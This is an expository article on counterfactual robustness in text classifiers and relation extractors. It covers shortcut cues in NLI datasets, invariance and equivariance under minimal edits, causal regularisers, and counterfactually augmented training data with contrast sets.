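# Counterfactual robustness in language models: whether a model responds to the entity or relation that changed

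## Entities, relations and misleading cues in text models

A text model is counterfactually robust if its answer about a text changes when, and only when, the part of the text that determines the answer changes. Researchers test for this by altering a few words and comparing the model's output before and after. The subject drew attention in the late 2010s, when several groups found that models could score well on standard tests without doing the task those tests were supposed to measure.

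Much of this research concerns two kinds of model. One is the classifier, which assigns a text one label from a fixed list. In the usual example, the text is a film review from the website IMDb and the label is "positive" or "negative". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a review, correctly labelled negative, which says that a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". The classifier computes a probability for each label and returns the more probable one.

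An extractor pulls out entities (people, companies, places and other things with names) and the relations between them. Relation extraction is the task of finding which relation, if any, a text states between two entities. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentence "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage", which a good extractor turns into the entity-relation-entity triple (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple). Many extractors are classifiers that receive a sentence with two marked names and choose from a fixed list of relations that includes "no relation". Others are language models that write the triple as text, which lets them handle new relations but also invent some.

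Large general-purpose language models can extract relations from text without special training, though training still helps. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on labelled relation data and compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received only a short instruction. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model found. On general text, the small model averaged 0.83, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.66. Its advantage came from the labelled examples. However, a model trained on one collection of examples can also learn that collection's accidental regularities, and the usual way of testing models does little to expose them.

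### Why a high test score can hide a shortcut

Developers normally split a collection of labelled texts at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the model's parameters, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy. This method detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect one that relies on a regularity running through the whole collection, because a random split puts the same regularity into both sets.

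*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set from the same source cannot show which of these rules a network has learned.

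Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ in a systematic way. For example, if most of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, a network can identify most of them by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Text classifiers have the same weakness. Wang and Culotta (2020) point out in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* that accuracy can look high on such test data and drop quickly when the data come from a different source.

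### Natural language inference without the premise

Researchers found the best-known shortcut in text in natural language inference, a task in which a model must classify how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it is definitely not true, and "neutral" if it might be true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions to the people who wrote one large dataset gave these examples: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

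That dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs. Its makers showed image captions to paid online crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The label describes how two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested this in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) by training a neural network on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 69% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label and 89% for the best models of the time, which received both sentences. The method beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten inference datasets they tried. On MultiNLI (MNLI for short), a successor to SNLI with more varied premises, it scored about 55%, compared with 35% for guessing.

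Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, independently got 67% on SNLI with a much cruder program, one that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. That so simple a method comes so close suggests that much of the signal lies in the choice of words. Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by computing, for each word *w* and label *l*,

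p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of the word's occurrences that fall under that label. In their count "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions too.

The writers' habits explain these numbers. A writer who has to contradict a caption quickly can deny it outright. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) gives an example in which a caption about a boy in a large pool becomes "Nobody is in a pool". The writer can also say that the people in the caption are asleep, which rules out almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues also found that entailed hypotheses tend to be short and general, with "animal" where the caption had "dog", while neutral ones are longer and often add a purpose. The worked example in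 the instructions has both the general wording and the added purpose, and the writers may have followed it.

A hypothesis-only score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a full model, which receives both sentences, uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into an "easy" group, which their word-counting program got right, and a "hard" group, which it got wrong. The strongest full model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They took this as evidence that full models rely heavily on the giveaway words. The gap supports this, though pairs without an obvious clue may also be harder for other reasons.

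Replacing the crowd workers with language models has made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and had them write new hypotheses for the same captions. They trained BERT, a smaller language model, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Its accuracy was 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs, mostly to contradict captions about something else.

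Newer datasets can avoid this clue. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models with 27 billion parameters scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. But such low scores show only that the hypotheses alone don't reveal the labels, and the premises can still contain clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an extreme case in which every SNLI pair is copied three times, each copy gets a different label, and each premise is replaced with the name of that label. The hypothesis then carries no information about the label, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model given both sentences can label every pair correctly without any inference.

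### What makes a cue spurious

The word "nobody" in a hypothesis and the position of a star are spurious cues because they predict the label without determining it. The basic test is to imagine changing only the cue. If the correct label would stay the same, the cue does not determine the label, however well it predicts it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the tide, which rises and falls in step with the amount of light at night. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky, because the moon causes both changes.

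Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) observe in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that ordinary statistics cannot express this distinction. Training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the label, and the usual measures of association do not show where an association came from.

A word's correlation with a label does not show whether changing the word would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that half of the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and that 80% of the pizza sentences are favourable but only 20% of the sushi ones. Then p(positive | "pizza") is 0.8, which could also be the value for a word that expresses praise. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentence favourable, while replacing "amazing"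 with "greasy" turns it into a complaint. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, p(positive | "pizza") could fall to 0.2, and a classifier that had relied on the word would misclassify reviews. "Amazing" is far less likely to change its meaning between groups of reviewers.

Word counts can also make an important word look irrelevant. If half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, the presence of a negation doesn't by itself help predict the label. But removing the negation from "the pizza wasn't good" still reverses the verdict. Counts can therefore measure how well a word predicts the label, but not whether changing that word would change the label.

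Causal analysis can distinguish a word that affects the label from one that only correlates with it, because it asks what would happen to the label if someone changed the word. In SNLI, the instruction to write a contradiction fixes the label and also prompts the writer to use "nobody", so it is a common cause of both.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews. Its prediction changes when "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances, replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor. The names carry information about genre, and in their view, whether a rating model may use genre depends on what the model is for. Eisenstein goes further and argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

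Negation words can mislead a model, but the model also needs them to answer correctly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts negation with the name of a director in a film review, which a model should ignore because the name isn't needed to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. If the premise is that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, there is no contradiction without "not", so the model has to use the word. It goes wrong only if it answers "contradiction" wherever "not" appears and disregards the rest. For cues like this, the spurious part is the rule that the word is enough by itself, and a test that only deletes the word will not reveal whether a model follows that rule.

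### Changing one thing at a time

The imagined change becomes a practical test once somebody writes the altered text down. A counterfactual edit sets one chosen factor in a text to another value and leaves the rest as it was. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and inference pairs in this way. The sentence about Steve Jobs allows at least three such edits, each a single substitution:

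| What changed | Edited sentence | Correct triple |
|---|---|---|
| An entity | Tim Cook founded Apple in a garage | (Tim Cook, founded, Apple) |
| The relation | Steve Jobs joined Apple in a garage | (Steve Jobs, joined, Apple) |
| An irrelevant detail | Steve Jobs founded Apple in a kitchen | (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple) |

The first edited sentence is false, but the extractor's job is to report what the text states, so the name in the triple should change and the relation should stay "founded". An extractor that answers "chief executive of" has inferred the relation from the two names, an error that He and colleagues document. The second edit keeps the names and changes the relation, so an extractor that still answers "founded" has not responded to the only word that changed. The third edit should have no effect unless the list of relations includes the place where a company began, in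 which case the garage would be part of the answer.

Each edit tests whether the model responds to what changed. Accuracy on the original sentence doesn't measure this, because an extractor that relies on the names and one that relies on the verb both return (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple).

In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this count doesn't show whether a trained model uses the word as a cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests which cues of this sort a model uses. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests identified ten that were associated with a particular label in MNLI. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had been using the pattern.

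BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, used six. The pattern pairing "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis affected neither model, although it raised the odds of its label tenfold. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure on film reviews, their statistical tests again found words closely associated with a label, but removing them while keeping the sentiment produced no significant shift for any of the 13 patterns they could test. They had expected this, since reviewers express their verdicts through words of praise and blame.

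In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

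## What a correct response to an edit looks like

Three responses to an edit can be correct, depending on what changed and what kind of output the model produces. Let *x* be a text, *e*(*x*) the same text after an edit, and *f*(*x*) the model's output for *x*.

When the edit changes only an irrelevant factor, the output should stay the same:

*f*(*e*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Invariance means that a model's output stays the same after an edit, and replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a restaurant review is a suitable test of it. Models that return a probability seldom return exactly the same number for two texts, so a definition has to allow for small differences. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) require |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε for every text *x* and edited version *x*′, where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for *x* and ε is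 the largest difference they accept. One of the toxic-comment classifiers they studied gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

When the edit changes the factor that decides the answer, the label should change to a particular new value:

*f*(*e*(*x*)) = *y*′, where *y*′ ≠ *y*.

Here *y* is the correct label of the original and *y*′ the correct label of the edited text, which someone has to work out beforehand. Many tests use a weaker criterion. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules from earlier papers, each pairing a kind of edit with its expected effect on the output. The most common expectation is that the output stays equivalent, and the next most common is only that it differs. In a task with three labels, a model can meet that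 second expectation with a wrong answer, for example by switching from "entailment" to "neutral" when the edit turns an entailment into a contradiction.

An extractor's triple has to follow a change of name, as in the sentence where "Tim Cook" replaced "Steve Jobs". If σ stands for replacing one name with another wherever it occurs, the correct response is

*f*(σ(*x*)) = σ(*f*(*x*)).

When the entities in a text are renamed, a model should extract the same triples as before, with the new names in place of the old ones. Mathematicians call this equivariance. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) writes the renaming of a triple with head entity *h*, relation *r* and tail entity *t* as σ · (*h*, *r*, *t*) = (σ(*h*), *r*, σ(*t*)), so the names change and the relation does not. For questions about a passage, *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*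 (2021) replaces a name in the passage, the question and the reference answer, and a model is right only if it returns the new name.

The formula also covers relation classifiers. A label such as "founded" contains no names, so σ doesn't change it and the requirement becomes *f*(σ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). The classifier should therefore give the same output after the edit, even though the extractor should give a new one.

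For models that write free text, "the same output" can't mean the same words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. It defines *H*(*Y*) as the substance of a response *Y*, meaning its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, and requires *H*(*Y*) to have roughly the same probability distribution under both prompts. No general formula for *H* exists, so the paper uses other models to score the responses.

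### One sentence and five edits

For example, two systems might receive the sentence "Facebook acquired Instagram in 2012". A relation classifier chooses the relation of Facebook, or the company that replaces it, to Instagram from a list that includes "acquired", "acquired by", "sued" and "no relation". A triple extractor writes its answer as text.

| Edit | Edited sentence | Relation classifier | Triple extractor |
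|---|---|---|---|
| None | Facebook acquired Instagram in 2012 | acquired | (Facebook, acquired, Instagram) |
| Replace the subject | Google acquired Instagram in 2012 | acquired | (Google, acquired, Instagram) |
| Replace the relation | Facebook sued Instagram in 2012 | sued | (Facebook, sued, Instagram) |
| Swap subject and object | Instagram acquired Facebook in 2012 | acquired by | (Instagram, acquired, Facebook) |
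| Negate the statement | Facebook did not acquire Instagram in 2012 | no relation | no triple |
| Change the date | Facebook acquired Instagram in 2013 | acquired | (Facebook, acquired, Instagram) |

If an edit replaces the subject, the classifier should give the same answer, but the extractor should output the new name. Swapping the two names should change the classifier's label, because Facebook is now the company that was bought. The extractor should keep the same relation and exchange the names.

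The correct label after the swap also depends on the labeling convention and the relation. If the classifier is always asked about the first company in the sentence, the label is still "acquired". Cho and colleagues list separate rules for symmetric relations, where a swap should change nothing ("Facebook merged with Instagram"), and asymmetric ones, where it should produce the opposite relation. Swapping the names in the text is also different from restating the fact from the other side, which Chang and colleagues define as rev(*h*, *r*, *t*) = (*t*, *r*˘, *h*), where *r*˘ is the inverse relation, as "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". By this rule, (Instagram, acquired by, Facebook) states the same fact as the original triple, so a fair test has to accept either.

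Judging whether two answers match is difficult in practice. When Cho and colleagues ran the swaps on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, three models from 2023 and 2024, they counted violations in 6% of the symmetric cases and 80% of the asymmetric ones. The models answered in free text, and a program checked whether two answers meant the same. Across all the relation extraction tests, that program also rejected about 87% of the answers to the unedited texts. Some of the rejected answers were valid alternatives, such as "son" and "successor" for two kings named Charles. The 80% is therefore a poor measure of how often the models missed a reversal.

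The correct response to negation depends on the output format. The negated sentence leaves open whether Facebook bought Instagram in some other year, but it doesn't state that an acquisition happened. A classifier with no negative labels should therefore return "no relation", while an extractor that can record denials should return (Facebook, not acquired, Instagram). The date, like the garage in the sentence about Steve Jobs, is irrelevant only because neither system reports it.

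### Invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch and colleagues give invariance a causal definition. Let *Z* be a factor that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the text that its author would have written if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had been the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′.

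The notation *X*(*z*) comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. In that field, "consistency" is the axiom that if *Z* actually has the value *z*, then *X*(*z*) is the text we observe. This axiom is unrelated to the consistency scores that researchers calculate from a model's answers to edited texts.

Only one of the two texts in the definition already exists, so a person or program has to write the other and choose its wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of changing a patient's gender. An editor can change "patient gender: male" to "patient gender: female" or change the pronouns instead, and a model may respond differently to the two versions. In causal inference, an intervention that bundles a factor with the means of changing it is called a compound treatment. A change in the output may therefore come from the wording,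 so testers need a control for it.

Edited pairs are also hard to obtain, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a sign of invariance in ordinary data. They found that what that sign is depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, because they vote after reading it. The label causes the text when a reviewer gives a star rating and writes the review to explain it. The label also causes the text in MNLI, since its writers composed each hypothesis to fit a label.

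Write *Y* for the label, ⊥ for "is statistically independent of" and | for "among examples with the same". The theorem then says that a counterfactually invariant *f* must satisfy one of these conditions:

- *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y* if the label causes the text.
- *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* if the text causes the label and there is no selection, whether or not *Y* and *Z* have a common cause. Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depended on both *Y* and *Z*.
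- *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y* if the text causes the label, *Y* and *Z* have no common cause, and their association is purely spurious, though selection may be present. "Purely spurious" means that anyone who knows *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* doesn't affect can learn nothing more about the label from the rest.

Each condition suggests a regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the model's ordinary error. The marginal penalty grows with the difference between the distribution of the model's predictions for texts with *Z* = 0 and the distribution for texts with *Z* = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately within each label.

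The wrong penalty can hurt because it may penalize correct answers. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to tell from an Amazon review whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", and *Z* was whether the review gave a high or a low rating. The product's category affects what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the text. By design, 70% of the low-rated reviews in the training data were about clothing, but only 30% of the high-rated ones were. A classifier that was always right would reproduce this 40-point gap, and the marginal penalty would push it to close the gap, either by making mistakes or by responding to the rating. The conditional penalty avoids this conflict, since among reviews of clothing the right answer is always "clothing".

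To test the result, the researchers swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives in the reviews. The marginal penalty made this classifier more sensitive to the swaps, while the conditional penalty made it less sensitive. In an artificial version of the problem, they added a meaningless suffix that carried *Z* to the words "the" and "a". Changing the suffix flipped 1.4% of the predicted labels under the conditional penalty and, at best, 2.8% under the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to secure invariance also greatly reduced accuracy. On MNLI, with negation words as *Z*, the conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy on the combination of label and cue where accuracy was lowest, while the marginal penalty didn't improve it. For helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, only the marginal penalty worked.

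However, the independence conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose replacing one actor's name with another turns the prediction from negative to positive in half of all film reviews and from positive to negative in the other half. The share of positive predictions is then the same for both actors, so independence holds even though every prediction depends on the name. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often a prediction with two possible values stays the same when *Z* changes. The experiments with reviews show that the matching penalty can reduce sensitivity in practice, but this reduction could only be detected with edited texts.

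Fawkes and Evans also proved that, in almost all causal models with only discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that *Z* does not influence. If *Z* influences everything, the predictor must give the same answer to every input. How far this applies to language is unclear, because "almost all" allows exceptions and a single name usually doesn't affect most of a text. In the theory of Veitch and colleagues, an invariant predictor also gives up information that *Z* affects, even where that information would help in every dataset. They say it isn't obvious how to extend their approach to tasks with structured outputs, such as question answering. In extraction, which also has structured outputs, an output that never changed would be wrong after every change of name.

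### Over-reaction and under-reaction

A model can fail an edit in two opposite ways. It over-reacts if its output changes when the correct answer has not, and it under-reacts if its output stays the same when the correct answer has changed. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call examples that cause these failures "fickle" and "obstinate". If *O*(*x*) is the true label and the model was right about *x*, an edited text *x*′ is

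- fickle if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*);
- obstinate if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*).

Over-reaction doesn't require any fault in the learning. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider biographies in which the label is a person's occupation and the cue *s* is gender, which shows in names and pronouns. They assume that occupation and gender affect the text separately. For a model that has learned the training data perfectly, the log-odds of the label are then the log-odds that the job description alone supports, plus

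λ(*s*) = log [P(*s* | *Y* = 1) / P(*s* | *Y* = 0)].

Suppose men make up 70% of the surgeons in the training data and 30% of everyone else. If the job description in a biography, taken alone, makes it 50% likely that the person is a surgeon, the model will return 70% for a man and 30% for a woman. These probabilities are correct for the training data but wrong wherever the proportions differ.

The usual remedy for over-reaction is to train a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, which can cause under-reaction. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then searched for substitutions that would fool it. Synonym substitutions, which should not change the label, fooled an ordinary model 36% of the time and the specially trained one 11%. The rate for antonym substitutions, which should change the label, rose from 56% to 63%. For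 RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. In one example, the premise says that employers are still driving and the hypothesis says that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT correctly answers "entailment" with a probability of 99.3%. When "employee" replaces "employers" in the hypothesis, it still answers "entailment", at 99.5%.

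Substituting an antonym doesn't always change the correct label, as when "bad weather" replaces "great weather" in a premise that goes on to recommend going out anyway. But both models were tested with the same procedure, so such cases don't readily explain the rise. The trade-off is not inevitable. A different method of training against synonym attacks cut their success rate against BERT to 22% and left the rate for antonym attacks at about 57%, the same as with ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on both kinds of edit, antonym attacks succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%, both lower than with ordinary training.

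Research on images had already suggested why the two failures are linked. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that keep their answer under any change below a fixed size. But a small change can also alter the correct answer. Changing 20 pixels, for example, can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change up to a certain size. The researchers then altered digits by hand within that limit until people read them differently. The classifier agreed with the people on 12% of the altered digits, because it kept its original answers when the correct ones had changed.

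In text, too, the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the meaning changes. Changing the single word "employers" to "employee" changes the label, while a paraphrase can alter nearly every word without changing it. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing a distance measure that always places texts or images with the same label closer together than those with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. No simple similarity threshold can therefore determine which edits a model should ignore.

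Training a model to ignore one factor can also weaken its response to another. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, discuss comments about transgender people. Human raters labelled "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" as toxic, but not "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists", because it only describes what others say. A widely used toxicity detector flagged both. The detector could be trained to give the same score whichever group a comment mentions, but if attacks in the training data mostly target one group, removing the influence of the group's name may also remove some of the influence of the attack. Balashankar and colleagues therefore require the output both to ignore the group and to respond to the comment's intent.

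### Whether names should ever matter

Hiding all names from a relation extractor would be a strict way to remove entity bias. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) tested this on TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 examples with 42 relation labels. BERT's F1 score was 0.68 with the full sentence and 0.57 when neutral markers replaced both names. When the markers gave each entity's type, such as "person" or "date", the score rose to 0.69. Most of the useful information in a name is therefore the entity's type. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) points out that anyone can tell JFK International Airport is an airport, which rules out many relations.

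Peng and colleagues then examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when it could not see the names. In 42% of them, the sentence expressed the relation clearly and BERT misread it, which suggests that it had been relying on names to make up for poor reading. In another 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation. For example, one sentence mentions "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby", and the correct relation is her religion, which nothing in the phrase indicates once "Baptist" is hidden. The remaining 27% became ambiguous. TACRED has separate labels for living in a country and living in a state or province, so a sentence about a woman's transfer to "Camp Hope, Iraq" needs the first label. Replacing "Iraq" with "Texas" would change the correct label even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

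Replacing a name with another of the same type is not always enough to preserve the relation. One TACRED sentence says that a ministry identified a boy as Ruben and the press identified him more fully as Ruben van Assouw. The relation is "alternate names", and the shared first name is good evidence for it. Replacing each name with an unrelated one would remove that evidence. A reasonable test therefore requires the relation to stay the same only when the new name is of the same type and any link between the names survives. The renaming procedure for reading comprehension preserves the type, for instance by replacing a male first name with another male first name.

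But names can also mislead a model. BERT scored 0.47 on TACRED when given only the two names. When given the full sentence, it made mistakes that Peng and colleagues attribute to the relations a name had appeared with in the training data. "Washington" had appeared there only with the state-of-residence relation, and the model chose that relation for a woman who "was born in Washington state".

Edits that swap words for social groups also require a judgement about whether the output should change. Garg and colleagues generally require a classifier to give both versions of a comment the same toxicity score, but they exempt some pairs. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so equal scores would be wrong for at least one of them. They had no general way to identify such pairs, so they concentrated on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where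 they expected fewer exceptions.

Demir and colleagues make the choice explicit for each prompt. Working with domain experts, they wrote rules for sorting about 2,500 pairs of prompts into three groups: "invariant" if both versions should receive the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the demographic detail, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the invariant pairs, using ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of each response. The responses became more helpful but also differed more between the two versions of a prompt. They acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable views about when a person's race or gender should change an answer, and they decided to release the pairs without the evaluation rubrics to avoid presenting those views as ground truth.

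## Testing text classifiers with minimal edits

Testing a model for these failures requires edited texts with reliable labels. Minimal edits are the most informative. These are counterfactual edits that change only the words that the new value requires, so a change in the output has few possible explanations. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues collected thousands of minimal edits by paying crowd workers to edit texts, whereas earlier projects had mostly paid crowd workers to label texts.

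### Paying people to reverse a text

The researchers excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive. Two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, revised each review. The researchers asked them to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one approved revision at random for each original. They had approved neither revision for 60 of the reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

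The editors made many kinds of changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put words of praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

More than one edit can satisfy the third instruction. Kaushik and colleagues had two editors' revisions of the same review to compare, and divided the number of positions both editors had changed by the number either had changed. This overlap averaged 26%, falling from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. A revised review is therefore one of many lightly edited versions that reverse the verdict, and a model might handle another version differently.

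For natural language inference, the researchers drew 2,500 premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis and others only the premise, once for each of the two labels the pair didn't already have, so each original received four revised versions. One premise describes an older man with glasses. "The man has no glasses" contradicts it, "The man wears glasses" follows from it, and "The man wears bifocals" is neutral.

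Three other workers checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data and kept 6,664 revised pairs for training and 1,600 for testing. Each revision cost $0.65 and each check $0.15, and the whole study cost $10,778.

### How the classifiers of 2019 did

Kaushik and colleagues first trained a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that processes text in both directions, on 1,707 original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained it on the originals and their revisions together. Training data to which researchers have added edited versions of its own examples, with correct labels, is called counterfactually augmented data. The network then classified 81.7% of original reviews correctly (81.5% in the table of results) and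 92.0% of revised ones.

Doubling the number of reviews did not cause the improvement. The network scored 59.6% on revised reviews when trained on 3,400 original reviews and no revisions, and 68.0% when trained on 19,000 originals.

A simpler classifier, which gives each word a weight, shows what went wrong. After training on the original reviews, it treated "romantic" as a sign of a favourable review and "horror" as a sign of an unfavourable one. Editors left these words unchanged because they express no verdict. When the original and edited reviews are combined, "horror" appears in both a review and its reversed version, so it no longer predicts the label.

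BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had already learned from much more text, in which the spurious patterns may not have held.

Spurious cues may not explain the whole drop, because the revised reviews had patterns of their own. The Bi-LSTM trained only on revised reviews scored 89.1% on other revised reviews but 62.5% on originals, so accuracy dropped in this direction too. BERT also learned to distinguish original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy.

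The editors' habits don't affect reviews from other sources, so these reviews provide an independent check. Combined training raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews and from 78.0% to 86.2% on Yelp reviews, compared with training on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained about five points on Amazon and four on Yelp. Across five kinds of model and three outside sources, accuracy fell in only one case, by less than a point. However, these were all sentiment tasks, and a model can learn only from the kinds of change its editors made.

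Inference was harder for BERT. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, after training on different mixtures of pairs.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 6,600 revised | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

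Training on 500,000 original pairs, 300 times as many as before, raised accuracy on revised premises by less than 15 points but left it 36 points below accuracy on the originals. A model trained on one-sixtieth as many pairs, including revised ones, scored ten points higher on revised premises. On revised hypotheses, however, the model trained on 500,000 original pairs remained the best.

Revised premises are so hard because the hypothesis, with all its giveaway words, stays the same while the correct label changes. A model that ignores the premise gives one answer to the original pair and to both of its revised premises. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of them. A hypothesis-only model with accuracy *a* on the originals should therefore score

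(1 − *a*) / 2

on revised premises. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on 500,000 hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on original pairs, for which the formula predicts 15.5%, and the measured figure was 15.4%. No such model can exceed 50%, so the 54.3% for BERT shows that it made some use of the premise.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the people who build a dataset should also edit its test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different label. They preferred these experts to crowd workers because a dataset's builders know best which ability it should measure. They made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours.

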